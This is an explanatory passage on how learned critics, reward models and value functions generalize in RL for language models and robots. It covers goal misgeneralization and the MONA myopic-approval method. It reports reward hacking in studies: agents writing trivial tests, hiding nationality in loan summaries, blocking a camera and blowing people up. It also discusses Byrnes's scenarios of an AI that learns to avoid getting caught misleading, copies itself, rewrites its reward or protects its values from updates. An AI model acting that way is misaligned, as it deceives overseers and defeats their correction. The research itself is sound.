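A critic that starts from a reward model can begin with the wrong values, even if the pretrained network has useful features. A reward model learns only from finished answers, so it tends to give unfinished ones low scores. When it is used as the critic, values rise as the answer gets longer, whether or not the reasoning is good. If each token raises the value by 0.01, GAE at λ = 0.95 gives a token 100 places from the end an advantage of about 0.20 and one ten places from the end only 0.08. Training therefore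 favours early tokens, and the answers get shorter.

The second choice was to train the critic with λ = 0.95. The final reward then has a weight of only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, in the target for a token 100 places earlier, and nearly all the rest comes from the critic's own estimates. In the corridor, repeated passes still carried the label back. Here, each round produces new answers, so the label can reach earlier tokens only through the network's features, while most of the estimates are still poor.

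### Dropping the critic or repairing it

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) avoids the problem by having no critic. The model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer's advantage is

(its reward − the group's average reward)/the group's standard deviation

If two of eight answers are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the correct ones get an advantage of about 1.73 and the others about −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a sound first step in a failed solution is penalized as much as the mistake that ruined it. If all eight answers earn the same reward, their advantages are all zero and they provide no training signal.

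GRPO avoids training a second large network, and it computes its baseline from observed rewards instead of an estimate that may be wrong. But it needs a reward for every answer in the group. A program can supply these easily, while a person would have to judge eight answers to each question. A critic could in principle estimate the baseline from judgments of answers to other questions.

Yuan and colleagues' method, VC-PPO, keeps the critic but changes how it learns. It first trains the critic on the final rewards of answers from a fixed policy. During the main training, the critic uses λ = 1 and the policy uses a lower λ. In a comparison with shorter answers, a model trained with VC-PPO solved 41.9% of AIME problems, and one trained with GRPO solved 35.8%. Using λ = 1 for the policy as well reduced VC-PPO's score to 29.4%, so some bootstrapping in the advantages helped even though the critic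 learned better without it.

The length of the critic's initial training also affected the results. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored 20.6% with a critic trained beforehand for 50 steps, 30.1% with 100, and 25.1% with 150. Yuan and colleagues suspect overfitting at 150 steps. With longer answers allowed, VC-PPO beat GRPO on AIME by 48.8% to 38.9% but scored slightly lower on graduate-level science questions, 48.8% against 49.4%. Most of the training problems were mathematical, so the better critic gave no clear advantage outside mathematics.

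Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, extended the method and made the policy's λ depend on the length *l* of the answer:

λ = 1 − 1/(0.05*l*)

This gives 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000, so the advantage of a token depends mainly on a stretch about 5% as long as the answer. At either length, the final reward's direct weight on the first token is only about two billionths. Early tokens therefore still depend almost entirely on the critic's estimates. The AIME scores show how much the critic's training mattered:

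| Method | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |
| GRPO | 47 |
| DAPO, a later method without a critic | 50 |
| VAPO | 60 |
| VAPO without initial critic training | 11 |
| VAPO without a separate λ for the critic | 33 |
| VAPO without the length-dependent λ | 45 |

VAPO also trained the model to imitate its own correct answers, which added about 6 points, so the critic may not explain all of VAPO's lead over DAPO. VAPO and VC-PPO both show that a pretrained critic can work on long answers, but their critics learned from complete outcomes, and only the policy's advantages used bootstrapping.

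### Training step scores with temporal differences

Bootstrapping plays a more direct part in *TDRM* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025). It trains a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. Engineers often train such models on separate marks, 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one. TDRM replaces the mark on every step but the last with an n-step target, limited to the range from 0 to 1:

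min{1, max[0, r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₙ)]}

V(sₙ) is the model's own score for a later step. The rewards depend on the marks and on length, and range from 1 to 2 for correct steps and from −10 to 0 for wrong steps. With n = 1, a correct step therefore always has a target of 1, whatever the model predicts for the next step, and the bootstrapped value can change the target only for wrong steps with small penalties. With n = 3, the main setting for reinforcement learning, a correct step just before a serious error can get a target of 0. Most of that change comes from the recorded marks, because the rewards can be much larger in magnitude than any value estimate.

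The new scores were smoother, with an average TD error of 0.174 from step to step, compared with 0.281 for a model trained on separate marks. A small TD error doesn't guarantee accurate values, as the section on bootstrapping showed, so a better test is whether the scores help to select correct answers. When choosing among 1,024 answers to each problem in a standard mathematics test, TDRM picked a correct one 58.4% of the time, compared with 56.2% for the model trained on separate marks and 54.8% for one trained only on final answers. With a different base model and 128 answers, TDRM did slightly worse than the model trained on separate marks, at 43.2% against 44.4%.

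Zhang and colleagues also used TDRM's scores as rewards for training eight language models on 2,500 problems. The scores alone gave worse results than an automatic answer checker for seven of the eight models. A mixture of 80% checker and 20% TDRM beat the checker alone for all eight, though sometimes by very little. For one mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, average accuracy was 44.9% with the checker, 27.5% with TDRM and 47.6% with the mixture.

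These gains may not come from temporal differences. An ordinary step-scoring model used alone brought the 7-billion-parameter model to 45.6%, but Zhang and colleagues don't report results for it in the same mixture. They also gave GRPO only a single TDRM score for each solution, taken just before the end, so the policy didn't receive separate credit for each step.

### Automatic checkers and human marks

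VC-PPO, VAPO and the reinforcement learning in TDRM all reward correct answers using a program that compares the final answer with a stored one. The program can mark every answer the model writes, so labels are never scarce. Their results show that a critic can help assign credit across a long answer, but not that it can extend a few human judgments to new questions.

The two kinds of label can also disagree about the same step. The checker in VC-PPO scores only the final answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and an invalid shortcut leads to the correct answer eight times in ten. An accurate critic would give the shortcut a value of 0.8, but a teacher marking each line would give it a 0. More training data wouldn't remove this disagreement, because the critic already estimates the expected reward correctly.

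TDRM learned from marks on individual steps, but Zhang and colleagues don't say whether people or a program made them. None of the three projects compared its critic or step scores with human marks on new solutions, so better results on mathematics problems don't show whether the values agree with human judgments.

### Robot values from marks of success and failure

Human labels play a larger part in recent work on robots. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained robots at the company Physical Intelligence to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble boxes. People labeled each attempt a success or a failure. The final step earned a reward of 0 if the attempt succeeded and a large negative number if it failed. Every other step earned −1. The value at each step of a successful attempt is therefore minus the number of steps remaining, which they rescaled to between −1 and 0 for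 each task.

Amin and colleagues' value function starts from a version of Gemma 3, a pretrained language and vision model, and takes camera images and a written instruction as input. Each training target is the full return from a given step to the end of the attempt, sorted into one of 201 bins, so training doesn't bootstrap from the function's own predictions. In a successful 200-second attempt with 50 control steps per second, one human judgment of success can provide targets for up to 10,000 steps. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that an off-policy method could in theory do better, but they found theirs simple and highly reliable.

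A later value estimate enters only when they calculate advantages:

A = r₀ + … + rₙ₋₁ + V(sₙ) − V(s₀)

Suppose the longest attempt at a task takes 1,000 steps, and the value rises from −0.6 to −0.5 over 50 steps. The total reward for those steps, divided by 1,000, is −0.05, so the advantage is −0.05 − 0.5 + 0.6, or 0.05. The robot has made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50. The preference for speed comes from the designers' choice of a −1 reward per step, since the person marked only whether the attempt succeeded.

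Training then adds the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the policy's input, depending on whether the advantage exceeds a threshold for the task. Human corrections always get the positive label, on the assumption that the person acted well. At run time, the policy's input includes the positive label.

On the harder laundry task and the espresso task, practice on the robot more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Another experiment tested whether the labels could change a specific habit. The robot often folded a shirt with the collar facing down, and people marked an attempt as successful only if the collar faced up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, without corrections or new demonstrations, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

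Human raters judged the attempts in these evaluations, so the results measure whether people approved of the outcome. They provide less evidence of how accurately the value function scores moments within an attempt. Amin and colleagues checked these scores by plotting them for selected episodes, where the scores fell at visible mistakes. They didn't compare the scores with independent human ratings.

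*ViVa* (2026) uses the same training method but builds the value function on a video-generation model, which predicts the robot's future state along with the current value. It reports consistent gains on three long manipulation tasks, but better task performance again does not show whether the values agree with people's judgments.

### Tests on new instructions, robots and surroundings

In October 2026, Liu, Du and colleagues reported a more direct test in *RoboValue*. They collected 2,792 test recordings of robots doing 35 tasks. People marked when each part of a task began and ended, when an error started and when the result of a correction became visible. The researchers tested specialized robot value models and general-purpose models that had received no training on these tasks, as well as some models that had seen one demonstration per task.

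The table shows results from three of the tests, in per cent. The first measures how often a successful attempt gets a higher final score than a failed one. The second pairs the same recording with the true instruction and four altered ones, which may, for example, name a different object. The model passes if the value rises more with the true instruction than with any altered one. The third checks whether values fall after an error, rise during a correction, and then rise or fall depending on whether the correction worked. It also includes attempts where the robot continues without correcting the error.

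| Model | Success above failure | True instruction above altered ones | Errors and corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flora, a robot value model | 90.0 | 69.5 | 26.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.4 | 46.7 | 32.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 88.6 | 50.2 | 28.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.1 | 52.8 | 23.3 |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 (8B), with one demonstration | 86.4 | 1.2 | 38.8 |

Random scores would give about 50%, 20% and 17%. The best models therefore usually match human judgments of which attempts succeeded, but much less often match judgments of what happened along the way. Several models raised their values while a robot tried to fix an error, then didn't lower them when the attempt failed. Bootstrapping from such values would also overrate the steps before a failed correction.

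Robo-Dopamine did especially poorly on instructions because its values often didn't change when the instruction did. Liu and colleagues suggest that it relies on resemblance to the demonstration. If so, a robot that put the wrong object in the right place might get a high value.

The models still judged success well in unfamiliar conditions. Flora scored 91.5% on a different robot and 89.9% in changed surroundings, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 90.3% and 88.8%. They had more trouble tracking how much of a task was already done. On recordings where similar images recur at different stages, the correlation between GPT-6.1 Sol's values and the true order of events fell from 0.90 to 0.78 with the new robot, and Gemini 4 Argon's fell from 0.52 to 0.40. In *PROGRESSLM* (2026), most vision-language models also estimated progress less accurately for everyday human activities than for robot motions.

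ProcVLM, a small model, provides the best evidence here that pretraining helps a little supervision generalize. Adapting it with one demonstration per task raised its accuracy at distinguishing success and failure from 62% to 83%, and its score on altered instructions from 14% to 51%. In changed surroundings, the adapted model scored 72% and 39% on the same two measures, compared with 56% and 16% without the demonstrations. Much of the benefit carried over to the new surroundings, but part of it depended on what the demonstrations looked like.

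These results measure agreement with people about events, such as whether a cup ended up in the right place, but not about matters of taste, such as whether a shirt is folded neatly enough. Liu and colleagues cite two other benchmarks, RoboRewardBench and Eval-Actions, that compare models' scores with human judgments of completion or quality. RoboValue also tests pretrained models as they are, so it can't show whether bootstrapping would move their values closer to human judgments or further from them.

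Some models appear to have learned to assign higher values as time passes. According to the survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), tests that use only successful, steadily advancing demonstrations can't distinguish these models from ones that measure progress. Liu and colleagues therefore played successful recordings forwards and then backwards, so that the task appeared to be undone. TOPReward-32B scored 93.6 out of 100 on forward playback but 25.3 on the combined test, because its values tended to keep rising. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 98.5 and 96.2.

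## When the labels fit more than one rule

A value function can be stable and accurate on every judged case and still be wrong about the next one, because the same labels often fit several rules. Suppose a robot delivers meals in an office building, and a person gives it +1 each time it arrives. Every approved delivery ends at the kitchen's red door, so the labels fit both "reach a red door" and "reach the kitchen."

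Bootstrapping builds a consistent value function for either rule. With γ = 0.9, the last three steps before the door are worth 0.81, 0.9 and 1 under both rules, and every TD error is zero. Then the company moves to a building where the red door leads to a storeroom and the kitchen door is blue. At a junction three steps from each door, the "red door" rule gives 0.81 to the storeroom route and 0 to the kitchen route, and the "kitchen" rule reverses these values. A robot with the wrong rule would go to the storeroom as efficiently as it used to go to the kitchen.

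More labels of the same kind don't help. If the two rules start out equally likely, they are still equally likely after a thousand approved deliveries, but one label for the storeroom door would show which rule is right. In the earlier example, the network couldn't separate states A and B because their features were identical. Here it could tell a red door from a kitchen, but nothing in training requires it to.

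When the labels fit more than one rule, the network's choice among them depends partly on which features stand out. Suppose a linear model represents each approved arrival with a redness feature of 2 and a kitchen feature of 1. The weights start at zero, and training changes each one in proportion to its feature until they reach 0.4 and 0.2, which give the approved door its value of 1. The red storeroom door then gets 0.8 and the blue kitchen door gets 0.2. The person never expressed a preference for red, and the red door gets the higher value only because the redness feature is larger.

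### What critics learned in CoinRun

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure. In goal misgeneralization, a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The researchers used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin earned a reward of 10 and was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin, the trained agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

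They also examined the critic, using 950 images from different stages of the levels. Its values were much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The game supplied the reward, so none of the labels were mistaken, and the critic had learned a rule that fitted all of them.

The policy had learned yet another rule. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, the critic's value peaked just in front of it, where the coin used to be. The agent ran through the wall and kept going right in all 114 cases. So even an engineer who reads a critic's values correctly may not predict what the policy will do.

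Another of their games suggests how bootstrapping can contribute. Agents earned a reward for opening chests, which required keys, and in training there were twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests, the agents went out of their way to collect keys they couldn't use. While keys were scarce, each one led to a reward, so a correct value function would have risen whenever the agent picked one up. Once there were more keys than chests, the extra keys no longer had that value.

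More varied training helps, though it's hard to predict how much is enough. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that spreading the coin over the last 20% of each level was enough for agents to find it anywhere. But Langosco and colleagues found that agents rewarded for reaching cheese near one corner of a maze kept heading for the corner until the cheese could appear over quite a large area during training.

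Training can also give more weight to the rare cases that separate the rules. If the kitchen has a red door in 99 of 100 training buildings, a robot that always goes to red doors earns 99% of the possible reward, so training for the highest average does little to change its behavior. In the remaining building it earns nothing, so its regret there is as large as it can be. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralization can persist under approximate training for the highest average return, but not under training that minimizes the largest expected regret. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust, although they didn't always find the policy that minimizes the largest expected regret. If the training relies on human labels, someone would still have to judge the building where the kitchen door isn't red.

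### Predicting the rule from the training history

When the labels fit more than one rule, the training history might determine which one an agent learns. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes. Some had one goal, such as a red cross, and others had a second goal in a later stage of training. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

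The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. A single score for each object, fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairwise choices, correctly predicted about 90% of the rest. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value it more and learned less about the second goal's new features.

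Brown and Young reproduce much of this with a model that has only ten hidden weights. In its simplest case, full training on a goal changes the weights as follows:

w ← w + [(c − u·w)/(u·u)]u

Here *u* lists the goal's features, scaled by how readily the network learns each one. The goal's current value is u·w, and *c* is the value at which training stops. With *u* = (2, 1) and *c* = 1, the formula gives the weights 0.4 and 0.2 from the delivery example.

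The order of training also affects what the robot learns. Suppose the robot had first learned to visit red doors of any kind, which sets the redness weight to 0.5. A red kitchen door is then already worth 1, so the robot learns nothing about kitchens from the deliveries, and a blue kitchen door is worth 0. If the deliveries come first, the blue kitchen door keeps its value of 0.2 after the training on red doors.

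The full model predicted the direction of about 88% of clear preferences, or 79% when Brown and Young left out the chance of reaching neither object. On the first measure, a version that considered only the last stage predicted 77%, and one that ignored the order of the stages predicted 87%, so the earlier goals mattered much more than their order. All the agents used the same algorithm and type of network, with one run for each training sequence, and the study measured choices, not critics' values. It is still good evidence that feedback from an earlier stage can affect how a system interprets later labels.

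### Values after the caregiver leaves

Some systems have to keep learning when nobody is there to judge them. In *Value Internalization* (2024), Rong and Kleiman-Weiner modelled this as a child and a caregiver. An agent in a small grid received a reward of 0.4 from the caregiver for reaching a green square and a penalty of 0.045 for each step forward. After 6,000 episodes the caregiver left. The agent kept learning, and its success rate soon dropped to zero. This was the correct response to its rewards, since it was still penalized for walking and no longer rewarded for reaching the green square.

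To fix this, they trained a reward model on the caregiver's rewards and used its predictions once the caregiver had gone. The agent then performed as well as one whose caregiver had stayed. In another test, the caregiver was present only in grids with one obstacle, and the agent continued alone in grids with five. An agent that learned from the predicted rewards did better than one that kept its old policy unchanged, and its performance wasn't significantly different from that of an agent that learned from the caregiver's real rewards. The reward model generalized better than the policy, as Finn and colleagues had often found.

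The result depended on how good the reward model's predictions were. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the model on a twelfth of the data, the agent earned more predicted reward but reached the green square less often. It had learned to move in loops, another case of a positive circuit.

A caregiver's approval can also fit more than one rule. In a version with two players, the agent had to move a boulder so that the other player could reach the green square, and the caregiver rewarded it only when the other player arrived. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that a real caregiver might naturally praise the agent for moving the boulder. A simple learner would then value moving boulders for its own sake, as in the earlier example of capturing queens in chess.

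### Continuing or stopping the updates

Developers can respond to a wrong rule by continuing to train until the rewards correct it. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Steven Byrnes (2025) argues that this leads to a different failure. He considers a future AI that learns somewhat as he thinks the brain does. One algorithm improves the AI's model of the world, and another, similar to TD learning, updates what it wants. As training continues, the second algorithm fits the AI's values more closely to the reward signal, including the signal's mistakes.

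Suppose the person approves a delivery after seeing a camera image of a meal on the kitchen counter. At first, only real deliveries produce such an image. Then the robot happens to send an old image and receives +1. If a real delivery takes ten steps, its first step is worth 0.9⁹, or 0.39, while sending the old image is worth 1. Each further update moves the robot's values towards these numbers, which are accurate predictions of the reward. In Byrnes's more extreme example, an AI rewarded for human approval could force people to approve.

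Stopping the updates before the first old image would prevent this, but the values would then depend on the concepts the system had at that point. If the new building has a canteen, a coffee bar and a room full of vending machines, a value attached to "kitchen" doesn't determine where the meals should go. Byrnes compares this to building on "shifting sand", because concepts are bundles of associations that change as a system learns. In a 2022 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode 18), the researcher Stuart Armstrong calls the breakdown of such concepts model splintering and compares it to physicists giving up the ether.

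Corrections after the event aren't always enough either. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes points out that a planning system uses its value function to choose among plans it has never tried, and the reward can correct the values only after the system has carried out a plan. If the plan was to copy itself elsewhere or rewrite its own reward function, the correction comes too late. He compares this to people who avoid an addictive drug. They would find it rewarding, but they decline it because of their existing values, so the reward never changes those values.

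Stopping early would be a good solution if a system learned the intended rule before the loopholes, but Byrnes doubts that it would. "Don't be misleading" is not obviously simpler than "don't get caught being misleading", and he expects a system to learn the second rule first, because people show annoyance only when they notice that they were misled. Stopping early would then preserve the rule against getting caught.

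He therefore considers pausing only some of the updates. His main example is compassion, where he suggests that people learn what suffering looks like when others are physically present and pause that learning when nobody is there. The learned response still operates when they think about someone far away, so they don't gradually learn that hurting an absent friend brings them no penalty. The delivery robot could similarly update its values only when the person had watched the meal arrive. An old image would then earn nothing, though the network might still assign it some value because it resembles a real delivery.

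The reward model in *Value Internalization* is a small working example of a selective pause. It learned only while the caregiver was present, then supplied rewards once the caregiver left. A poorly trained version kept its errors after that point, which shows the risk of pausing. A capable system might also pause its own updates by avoiding experiences that would change its values. Byrnes notes that this would protect bad values as well as good ones. His argument isn't tested with experiments, and he doesn't claim to have solved the problem.

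One reader replied in the comments that a language model may extend moral concepts better than Byrnes expects, since models such as Claude Opus can already reason in detail about unfamiliar moral cases, drawing on human writing and later training. The reader also said that much of morality comes from culture and explicit reasoning, and that few people before the 18th century objected to slavery, even when they saw the suffering it caused. Byrnes answers part of this in a footnote, where he says that strange cases in science fiction aren't really new to a model trained on the internet, but the future will contain situations that no text describes. In the comments he agreed that current language models are basically fine, mainly because they imitate people, but he expects reinforcement learning to have a growing influence.

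A pretrained network probably has a concept of a kitchen, which makes the right rule available. But the approved deliveries still don't show whether the reward is for reaching kitchens or red doors, so a model could explain the difference correctly and still have a value function that assigns high value to red doors. Clear instructions would help more than general knowledge, provided that training makes the value function depend on them.

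### Comparing what a policy seeks with what people judged

If the existing labels fit more than one rule, a system can look for situations where the rules give different results and ask a person about them. An approach called value correction does this by comparing the states people scored highly with the states a trained policy seeks out. For the delivery robot, the first set shows counters and ovens, and the second shows shelves of paper. If a classifier can easily tell the sets apart, the policy may have found either a loophole or a good solution that nobody had thought of. A person can usually tell which by looking at a pair of pictures.

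The system can also try to correct itself by retraining the reward model with the suspicious states marked as bad. In one demonstration, a video game gave points for helping people escape off the right side of the screen, and a yellow score bar grew with every rescue. The reward model learned to detect the yellow bar. Blowing people up made a large yellow frowning face appear, which the reward model scored even higher, so the policy learned to blow everyone up. After the reward model was retrained with those images as bad examples, the best policy saved almost everyone.

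A later test of the same game suggests the concept was still wrong. The reward model gave a growing bar without a rescue about the same score before the correction (0.58) and after it (0.60). The extra examples removed one bad behaviour, but they couldn't separate the rescue from the growing bar because no recording showed a rescue without the bar growing.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) described a system that generated the competing rules explicitly. It learned from levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then explored 50 levels without any rewards, this time with the coin elsewhere. It compared the two sets of levels and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person could choose between them by looking at one typical image for each.

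| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| Maximizes the average of both candidates | 65.4% |
| Maximizes the candidate the person chose | 71.7% |

One human answer improved the result more than any number of further labels on the original levels could have. The system still missed the coin more than a quarter of the time. The comparison with standard training also isn't quite fair, because the system practised on the new kind of level as well. The algorithm that generates the candidate rules is proprietary. The method also depends on the candidates including the right rule, which is easier to arrange for rules about a coin and a wall than for a person's idea of a good report.

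This differs from the active queries described earlier, which mostly target states where the reward models are uncertain. A critic that has learned to value red doors may show no uncertainty about the storeroom, so the system has to construct another explanation of the labels before it has grounds for a query.

### One-step training with human foresight

A more drastic way of returning to people is to stop bootstrapping across steps and let human judgment supply the foresight. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose this under the name myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours actions with a high r + γV(s′). MONA sets γ to 0 and replaces the learned estimate of the future with an overseer's approval:

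immediate reward + approval of the action's future usefulness

Like TAMER and COACH, MONA relies on a person to judge an action's future effects. It is meant to prevent reward hacks that take several steps, in which an early action earns nothing in itself but makes a later reward easier to get. Bootstrapping would credit the early action with the later reward, whereas MONA credits it only if the overseer can see why it is useful.

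Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to write correct but very easy tests. It received a higher measured reward than the model trained with MONA, but its code did worse on a separate set of good tests.

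In the second setting, a language model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinary agent learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. Given the same finances, it described a Welsh applicant's favourably and an English applicant's with suspicion. Changing only the nationality greatly reduced the ordinary agent's score, but not the MONA agent's.

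In the third setting, an agent on a grid had to push one box into a hole, after which a camera would end the episode. Ordinary training with a long horizon taught the agent to block the camera and push in two boxes, while MONA taught it to push in one. Hacking became more likely when the researchers let the agent optimize over more steps. But when they added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well.

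How the approval is computed also matters. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried having a frozen copy of the model finish the task and using the score of its decision as the approval. Hacking returned, because the trained model learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen one. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan looks good to the overseer, not on what happens when it is carried out. This rules out many automatic ways of scoring steps, including those that use the outcomes of completed attempts.

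MONA therefore makes systems less capable. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first took the move for a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose hacks were usually still easy to detect. MONA also can't prevent a hack that takes only one step, such as code that simply lists the expected answers.

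Learned approval may reduce performance even more. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) repeated the camera task with a trained classifier's predictions in place of perfect approval. In the original published results, neural network agents hacked 91.5% of the time under ordinary training, while under MONA they never hacked and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath's best agent with learned approval also never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so too little training probably explains most of the gap. Because the agent mostly failed at its task, the absence of hacking is also weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

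Removing bootstrapping, as MONA does, doesn't by itself determine which rule the delivery robot learns. MONA works if a person in the new building looks at the turn towards the storeroom and disapproves. It doesn't help if the approval comes from a model trained on the old deliveries, because that model can't tell red doors from kitchens either.

### What people said, would say and would endorse

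The phrase "what people want" can mean three things. The first is what a person said, which in the delivery example is +1 for each arrival at a red kitchen door. The second is what they would say if asked about a new case. They would presumably reject the storeroom, although no label records this. The third is what they would endorse after learning more and thinking it over.

The answers can differ even in simple cases. In the earlier example of the assistant that guesses figures, a reviewer may approve a confident report, then approve a second report with a guessed figure because the guess looks like a fact. They would withdraw both approvals after learning that the figures were guessed. A reward model that perfectly predicted the reviewer's initial answers would score the second report 1, although the reviewer would eventually give it 0.

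Ordinary TD training uses only the judgments people have already given. Value correction and MONA use further judgments, so they come closer to what people would say, but they also reproduce the mistakes in those judgments. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trained with MONA still has an incentive to make an action look better to the overseer than it is.

Reflection is harder to turn into a label because it is a process. Byrnes observes that when people decide whether a strange future counts as "human flourishing", they consider it from several angles and keep checking their own reactions. The term seems to extend reliably to new cases because people repeat this process each time they use it. A value function that learned the term from earlier cases has only the judgments that the process produced.

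Showing people what an action led to before they judge it is a partial substitute. Farquhar and colleagues mention a 2025 proposal to do this with simulated outcomes, so that raters stop rewarding chatbots for telling users what they want to hear. The reviewer who learns that a figure was a guess is in a similar position to these raters. But once approval depends on outcomes, a system can again gain by arranging outcomes that look good. MONA was designed to remove this incentive.
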